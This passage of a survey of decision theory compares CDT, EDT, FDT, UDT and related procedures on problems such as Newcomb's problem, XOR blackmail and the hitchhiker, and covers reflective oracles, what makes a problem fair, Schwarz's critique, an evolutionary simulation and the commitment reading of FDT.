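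Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium can be reached with some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers replace the coin tosses. This gives game theory a foundation in which other players are just part of the world, like rocks or clouds. When a game has several equilibria, though, the choice of oracle determines which one they play, and the definition leaves that choice open.

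#### Learning to predict the other players

So far the players have known each other's programs. Players who have to learn about each other face what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian will learn to predict her opponent if her prior gives his actual strategy nonzero probability. When both players are Bayesians, her prior must therefore include the strategy that is his best response to his own beliefs about her, and his prior must likewise include hers.

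Some small lists of strategies include the best responses to the strategies on them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player might consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until anyone defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If she expects her opponent to start defecting in round 20, her best response is to start in round 19, which is also on the list. But the list covers only one game and very few ways to play it.

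Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to make a list that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the list. Players who know the game and repeat it forever come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game, or even that other players exist, can still reach one by occasionally picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acting on it for a while. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1. Earlier theorems that seemed to rule this out do not apply, because they assume that every randomising strategy has a deterministic one close to it, and strategies that consult the oracle need not have one.

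Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. However, no one can tell when the guesses have settled, so this is far from a practical method.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows how a reflective oracle improves prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every program that might be generating the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Its own forecasts are not computable, so the programs it considers can't use them unless they have access to a reflective oracle. Suppose two players' moves alternate in a sequence of 0s and 1s, player 2 always copies player 1's last move, and player 1's moves follow no computable pattern. The ordinary method can fail to learn the copying rule, unless its probabilities are rescaled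 to sum to 1. Kusum compares the predictor that has an oracle with a hypothesis that applies the copying rule to player 2's moves and uses the predictor's own forecasts for player 1's. This hypothesis is among those the predictor considers, so its total advantage over the predictor cannot exceed a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description. The predictor must therefore learn the rule even though it can't predict player 1's moves.

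#### Oracles without CDT

An oracle leads to 0, 0 in Taylor's game only because the players follow CDT. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that also use reflective oracles but reason like followers of EDT. If each agent thinks the other has a 60% chance of making the same choice as it does, whatever that choice is, they choose 1, 1.

Meulemans and colleagues call the stable outcomes for such agents embedded equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are related to those of other agents. In an embedded equilibrium proper, each policy is the best response given how similar the agents really are. Their agents approach the subjective kind, which is a weaker guarantee because the agents may be wrong about acts they never try.

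Followers of both theories also need to share an oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that they do. In Dai's game, two copies each get $10 if one returns A and the other returns B. One reflective oracle might assign A to the first copy and B to the second, while another does the reverse. If the first copy consults one oracle and the second consults the other, both can return A and get nothing, even though each received a correct answer from its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle may be a more reasonable assumption for people with a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind.

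## How the procedures compare on the same problems

The table below collects the verdicts on the test problems from earlier sections. The last column is for subjective implication decision theory (SIDT), Jessica Taylor's rule of taking the act that implies the highest reward according to one's own beliefs. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a choice of worlds, weights or options that the procedure doesn't specify. "Open" means the procedure gives no answer until someone makes such a choice.

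| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | World counting | UDT | SIDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $10 bills | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10* | $10 |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box* | One box |
| Twins' dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate* | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain* | Smoke | Smoke* | Smoke* | Open |
| Cosmic ray | $100 | $1 or $100* | $100 | $100* | $100 | Open |
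| Hitchhiker, once in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay* | Pay* | Open |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box* | One box* | Open |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse* | Refuse* | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse* | Pay* | Refuse |
| Absent-minded driver (chance of continuing) | 2/3* | Open | 2/3 | Open | 2/3 | Open |
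| Death in Damascus | Open | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay* | Stay |
| Taylor's two-player game | 0 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The table assumes that followers of FDT and UDT choose a policy from the standpoint they had before observing anything, that followers of CDT are sure they are not simulations, and that followers of EDT give every option a nonzero probability. Taylor notes in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* that her rule is ambiguous when an agent has only partial knowledge, so the predictors in SIDT's column are perfect. She thinks that free choice is compatible with a perfect predictor only if the agent can't observe forecasts of what it will do. Someone who sees a full transparent box, or who has reached the city alive, has in effect observed such a forecast, so SIDT's cells for those two problems are open.

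FDT and UDT give the same verdict in every row, and SIDT matches EDT wherever SIDT gives a verdict. CDT, EDT and FDT each differ from the other two in at least one row. CDT and FDT differ only where a copy or forecast of the decision affects the payoff. In XOR blackmail the forecast affects only who gets a letter, and refusing to pay is the right choice under both theories. EDT and FDT differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't influence, and when the decision-maker learns something before choosing.

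World counting gives the same verdict as FDT except in counterfactual mugging, but eight of its twelve cells have asterisks because they depend on choices that shminux made separately for each problem. UDT has ten asterisks, all because Dai left M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", unspecified. FDT has only one, but it is less definite than this suggests, because Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of choice when they draw each problem's dependency graph by hand.

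### Six positions

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories using a causal diagram that pairs each variable with a second variable for the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism behind a decision is the decision rule, which in these problems is the same as a policy.

Theories then differ in two ways. An evidential theory conditions on the decision, a causal theory intervenes on it in a model of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes in a model that also treats logical dependence as a kind of causation. An updateful theory evaluates the act in the light of what the agent has observed, while an updateless one evaluates the rule and ignores the observation. With D for the act, R for the rule and O for the observation, the six combinations are:

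| Theory | Value of an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given D, O] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U given do(D), O] | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(D), O], logical model | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given R] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(R)] | One box | One box | Defect |
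| FDT | E[U given do(R)], logical model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Choosing a policy is therefore enough to get the $1,000,000 from a predictor, but not enough to make an agent cooperate with a twin. Both twins' policies come from the same source code, but in a physical model, changing the policy that one computer produces from that code doesn't change the other computer, so a follower of updateless CDT defects. Barnett's version can give a different answer because it locates the policy further back, in whatever both twins were copied from.

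The six positions also differ in what an agent must find out to apply them. An agent can apply EDT by watching similar agents and recording how they fare. Applying CDT requires someone to assign acts to such agents at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen. Nobody knows of an experiment, even in principle, that would show a follower of FDT what depends logically on her choice. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers consider dubious, such as the smoking lesion.

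Dai meant UDT to be evidential and updateless, but it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion problem, so MacDermott and colleagues would rather class it with FDT. SIDT belongs with EDT. World counting doesn't fit this classification, because shminux is updateless in the transparent Newcomb problem but updateful in counterfactual mugging.

### Three questions

A second map separates three questions that are easy to run together:

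1. How should one score a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities?
2. Which prospect goes with each option? This is the question of what to suppose when supposing an act.
3. How should choices made before learning something fit with choices made afterwards?

MacDermott and colleagues take expected utility for granted as the answer to question 1, and so do the procedures in the first table. But the scoring rule can change a verdict by itself. Under a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, one starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability. Suppose that the psychologist in counterfactual mugging asks for $100 on tails and offers $250 on heads:

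Expected utility of paying: 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $250 = $75

Buchak's rule with squared probabilities: −$100 + 0.5² × $350 = −$12.50

Refusing is worth $0 under both rules, so an updateless agent who is this cautious keeps her money. In Newcomb's problem, an equally cautious agent who weights the worlds as EDT and FDT do still takes one box, which scores $980,100, compared with $1,100 for taking both.

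CDT, EDT and FDT all differ on question 2. UDT gives the same answer as FDT, and SIDT's answer is close to EDT's. World counting has no fixed answer, so shminux could let the contents of a box vary with the choice while keeping the lesion the same whatever the choice.

Question 3 has at least four answers, most of which lead to different behavior in the hitchhiker's case. A naive agent decides afresh in the city and refuses to pay. A sophisticated agent foresees this while still in the desert and looks for a way to bind herself. A resolute agent plans to pay and does so, even if she would now prefer not to. An updateless agent also pays, but she doesn't need to have made a plan. If the psychologist's offer takes both of them by surprise, the resolute agent has no plan to carry out, while the updateless agent works out what the best plan would have been and follows it.

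UDT is updateless by definition. CDT and EDT in their usual forms don't settle question 3, and neither does world counting. The table assumes that followers of CDT and EDT solve each problem afresh, as they normally do.

The answers depend on each other. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that someone who always treats the same remaining choices in the same way, however she came to face them, must rank her options by expected utility. The proof also assumes continuity and a rich enough range of decision problems. An updateless agent doesn't meet Hammond's condition, because what she does now can depend on branches she can no longer reach. She therefore can't use his theorem to justify maximising expected utility, which further supports Dai's description of expected utility maximisation as a placeholder.

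### Predictors who punish a theory

We need a standard of success to tell from the verdicts which procedure is best. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how much utility its followers get, but they see a difficulty with this. Someone could keep a copy of an FDT follower and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT follower would always be punished, while followers of other theories might not be.

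Shminux claims in *Decisions are not about changing the world* that listing possible worlds avoids the difficulty. Suppose a predictor gives nothing to people who use one theory and $100 to people who use another, and on a different occasion reverses the rewards. There are four kinds of people: those who always use the first theory, those who always use the second, those who switch to whichever theory the predictor is rewarding, and those who switch to whichever he is not rewarding. Those who switch to the rewarded theory get $100 every time, so the list shows that they do best.

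But switching to the rewarded theory is itself a way of making decisions, and another predictor could pay nothing to people who do that. A commenter called dxu illustrated this with a red button and a blue button. The predictor works out which one the world counter will press. Anyone who presses that button gets nothing, and anyone who presses the other gets $1,000,000. The world counter presses the predicted button, so she gets nothing. Someone who chooses at random can expect $500,000, and someone who always does the opposite of the world counter gets $1,000,000.

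Shminux replied that he had asked for worlds that every agent sees as possible, and that the world in which the world counter wins is not possible for her. This is true, but in saying so he concedes the point, because she loses by being unable to reach a world that others can. The game resembles the one described earlier that pays nothing for whatever a given proof-based agent does. Dxu did not think it counted against world counting in particular. It is the kind of unfair problem that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, and no procedure is immune to all such problems.

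#### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on how she decides. Dxu's game is arguably fair, because once the predictor has settled on red, pressing red pays nothing and pressing blue pays $1,000,000, no matter who presses. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the world counter's score in this game with her rival's score in a matching game aimed at the rival, but they don't know how to construct the matching game in general.

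Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that the phrase "depends only on" is not neutral between the theories. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do best on fair problems. If it refers to what the agent can affect, a defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz sees another reading on which FDT does best on many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

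In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz adds a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes are the same, but a demon fills the opaque box if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody should take both boxes here. Someone who does gets $1,000 if they would one-box in the original and $1,001,000 if they would two-box. Schwarz considers this game no less fair than the original, since each demon rewards a disposition.

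There is a difference, because Newcomb's predictor responds to what you do in the problem you are facing and the new demon responds to what you would do in another one. But this difference doesn't help an agent who has to choose one policy for both. Suppose that the predictors are perfect and that she will face the original with probability p and the Revenge otherwise:

Would one-box in the original: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

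Would two-box in the original: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

One-boxing is the better policy only if p is above about 50.03%. A follower of UDT who has both programs on her list will make this calculation, so even UDT recommends one-boxing only to people who expect to meet Newcomb's predictor more often than the demon. One of Schwarz's readers thinks people can safely expect this, because they judge each other's trustworthiness all the time and rarely reward others for being untrustworthy. Schwarz wonders whether such cases still resemble Newcomb's problem once we account for how much people care about integrity, reputation and each other.

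In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski starts from a definition of a decision problem. The problem can depend on what a decision procedure would do in any number of situations, but not directly on the procedure's code. This rules out a predictor who pays people according to the name of their theory, but it allows Newcomb's Revenge, and also dxu's game if the problem contains its own copy of the world counter.

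Demski also tests for calibration, meaning that the beliefs a problem assigns to an agent should match what happens when that agent is put into it. The smoking lesion fails this test for followers of CDT, because if they all smoke, smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. The transparent-box problem passes the version of the test that Demski prefers. A stricter version requires that anyone the predictor imagines looking at a full box know that she might be imaginary.

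If one accepts calibration and judges procedures by their average score, UDT does best on each problem. But it needs initial probabilities that aren't given in the problem, and Demski counts this as a disadvantage, since CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs. David Lewis would have rejected the test, because he wanted decision theory to guide people who are somewhat wrong about themselves.

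A problem can also be impossible as described. For example, no predictor can be right 99% of the time about what every agent will do with transparent boxes, because an agent who takes one box only when the second box is empty will prove the predictor wrong every time. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation, such as a full box. The forecast is then about the agent's policy rather than the act that follows.

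### Ending up richer

Schwarz's main objection would stand even if everyone agreed on which problems are fair. Decision theorists have long accepted that irrational people can do better than rational ones. A man who would rather be ruined than pay hush money is unlikely to be blackmailed by anyone who knows this about him. Schwarz doesn't think this makes it sensible to refuse once somebody is blackmailing him. If he can escape ruin by paying $1, and nobody will ever blackmail him again, he should pay. Schwarz calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane", though he admits that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

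FDT recommends refusing to pay only if the blackmailer rarely targets people who would refuse. Suppose that a blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, and mistakenly approaches those who would not with probability e. If paying costs $1 and exposure costs $100,000, payers lose $1 and refusers lose e × $100,000 on average, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below one in 100,000. When a reader made this general point, Schwarz replied that such a reliable blackmailer is still possible, and that FDT's advice is wrong in that case.

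Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better at all, because the answer depends on which people we compare. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose $100,000. Among people who see two full boxes, those who take both get an extra $1,000. Followers of FDT do better only when the comparison includes everyone the blackmailers left alone and everyone who found an empty box. An engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime would make this wider comparison, and Schwarz concedes that selfish followers of FDT often do better in it. He thinks a better test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but again he can't prove it.

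Those who judge by results reply that situations where CDT does better are rare or impossible. If the blackmailer is never wrong, he never approaches a refuser, so no refuser suffers. One reader compares thought experiments to software tests. Each takes in a strategy and returns a score, and a theory that gets the top score on every test should also do well in less contrived situations. Schwarz replies that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails every test in his essay.

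He also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than never have existed. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A follower of CDT in his position has no children and is happier.

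A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this verdict, saying that by a calculation of expected value, winning agents refuse blackmail, cooperate with their twins, take one box and have the children. Other readers deny that the case is possible. They argue that the father can have faced the same choice only if his own existence depended on it too, and the same goes for his father, so some ancestor must have faced a different choice. Schwarz answers that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

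Schwarz would get the benefits of FDT by changing what the agent wants. Under CDT, a twin who cares about her sister's payoff as much as her own should cooperate, and a blackmail victim proud enough to prefer ruin to submission should refuse. These agents would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise.

### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, makes the wider comparison by simulation. Agents play a game many times in each generation. Then 1% of them reproduce and 1% die, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. A further 0.1% change type at random.

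The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of agents who always cooperate, agents who always defect and agents who follow FDT. Each player receives a signal about the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT here recommends cooperating only with players who appear to follow FDT. In the first generation, the followers of FDT average 6.8, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1, and FDT goes on to take over the population.

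When the signal is at most 60% accurate, followers of FDT always defect and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they outcompete the defectors. They can also take over when defectors start with a large majority, but only because mutation keeps supplying new followers of FDT. Without mutation, defectors continue to outnumber them by about nine to one.

In the second game, players face transparent boxes containing $1,000 and $10,000. FDT quickly wins if the predictor is right 99% of the time. When Topper chose the amounts and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, and the predictor was at least 68.9% accurate in those three.

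In the third game, players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two thirds of the average guess. The population settles at about 78% FDT followers and 22% CDT followers. But Topper assumes that CDT followers ignore each other's guesses, and acknowledges that this is a rather shallow way to model them.

The design has other limits. Topper left out EDT, whose followers would also treat a similar player's choice as evidence and might have done just as well. The followers of CDT in the first game are simply agents who always defect. No agent in the simulation can imitate an FDT follower's signal and then defect. Any agent programmed to cooperate with its own type would score the same as the followers of FDT, whatever its reasons.

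Topper writes that FDT never does worse than CDT, but this is false if players can't tell each other apart, as in Dai's puzzle, where a few CDT followers prosper among UDT followers. The simulation therefore supports the narrower claim that people who can recognise others who reason as they do gain by cooperating with them. Schwarz could accept that and still deny that average success in a population shows which choice is rational.

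### Which act, or which commitment?

Some philosophers think the rival theories address different questions. Will MacAskill suggests in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT has a different aim from CDT and EDT. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* firmly limits decision theory to the question of which decisions are wise, excluding which dispositions to have and how to program an AI. One commenter objected that this wins the argument only by defining the terms.

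The most developed form of this idea treats FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should bind herself to pay if she can do it before the driver looks at her. She should also bind herself in many situations that she can't foresee, so she might make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. She will then act much as FDT recommends, without having to believe that she can change the past or that paying in the city is rational in itself.

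A case of MacAskill's shows the harm such a commitment could do. In one version, you must take one of two boxes, and the right-hand box will cause you some minor trouble. The left-hand box is empty if a predictor forecast that you would take it on seeing a bomb inside. Otherwise it contains a bomb that will kill you painfully. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You can see the bomb. Under FDT, you should take the left-hand box, because people who would take it despite seeing a bomb nearly always find it empty and avoid the minor trouble. On the commitment reading, you had good reason to bind yourself to take it, but you have no good reason to take it now.

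Schwarz describes binding in a similar way. When the boxes arrive, a person who has bound herself to take one box carries out her plan like an automaton, without deciding anything. A rational person might therefore take one box without rationally deciding to. Schwarz is less sure that people should bind themselves to one-box in problems they have no reason to expect, since they might instead meet the demon from Newcomb's Revenge.

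Demski denies that both sides can be right. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that serve common purposes, much as an animal's organs do. Good advice shouldn't set these decisions against each other, as happens when the hitchhiker is told to want a commitment in the desert and to regret it in the city. An opponent can reply that people's purposes change as they learn things, and Demski allows that someone who is unsure what she values might have reason to update.

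The commitment reading also does not settle the whole dispute. Suppose the hitchhiker never bound herself to anything, the driver took her to the city by mistake, and she must now decide whether to pay. If FDT is only a theory of commitment, she has no commitment to keep and should refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would still tell her to pay.
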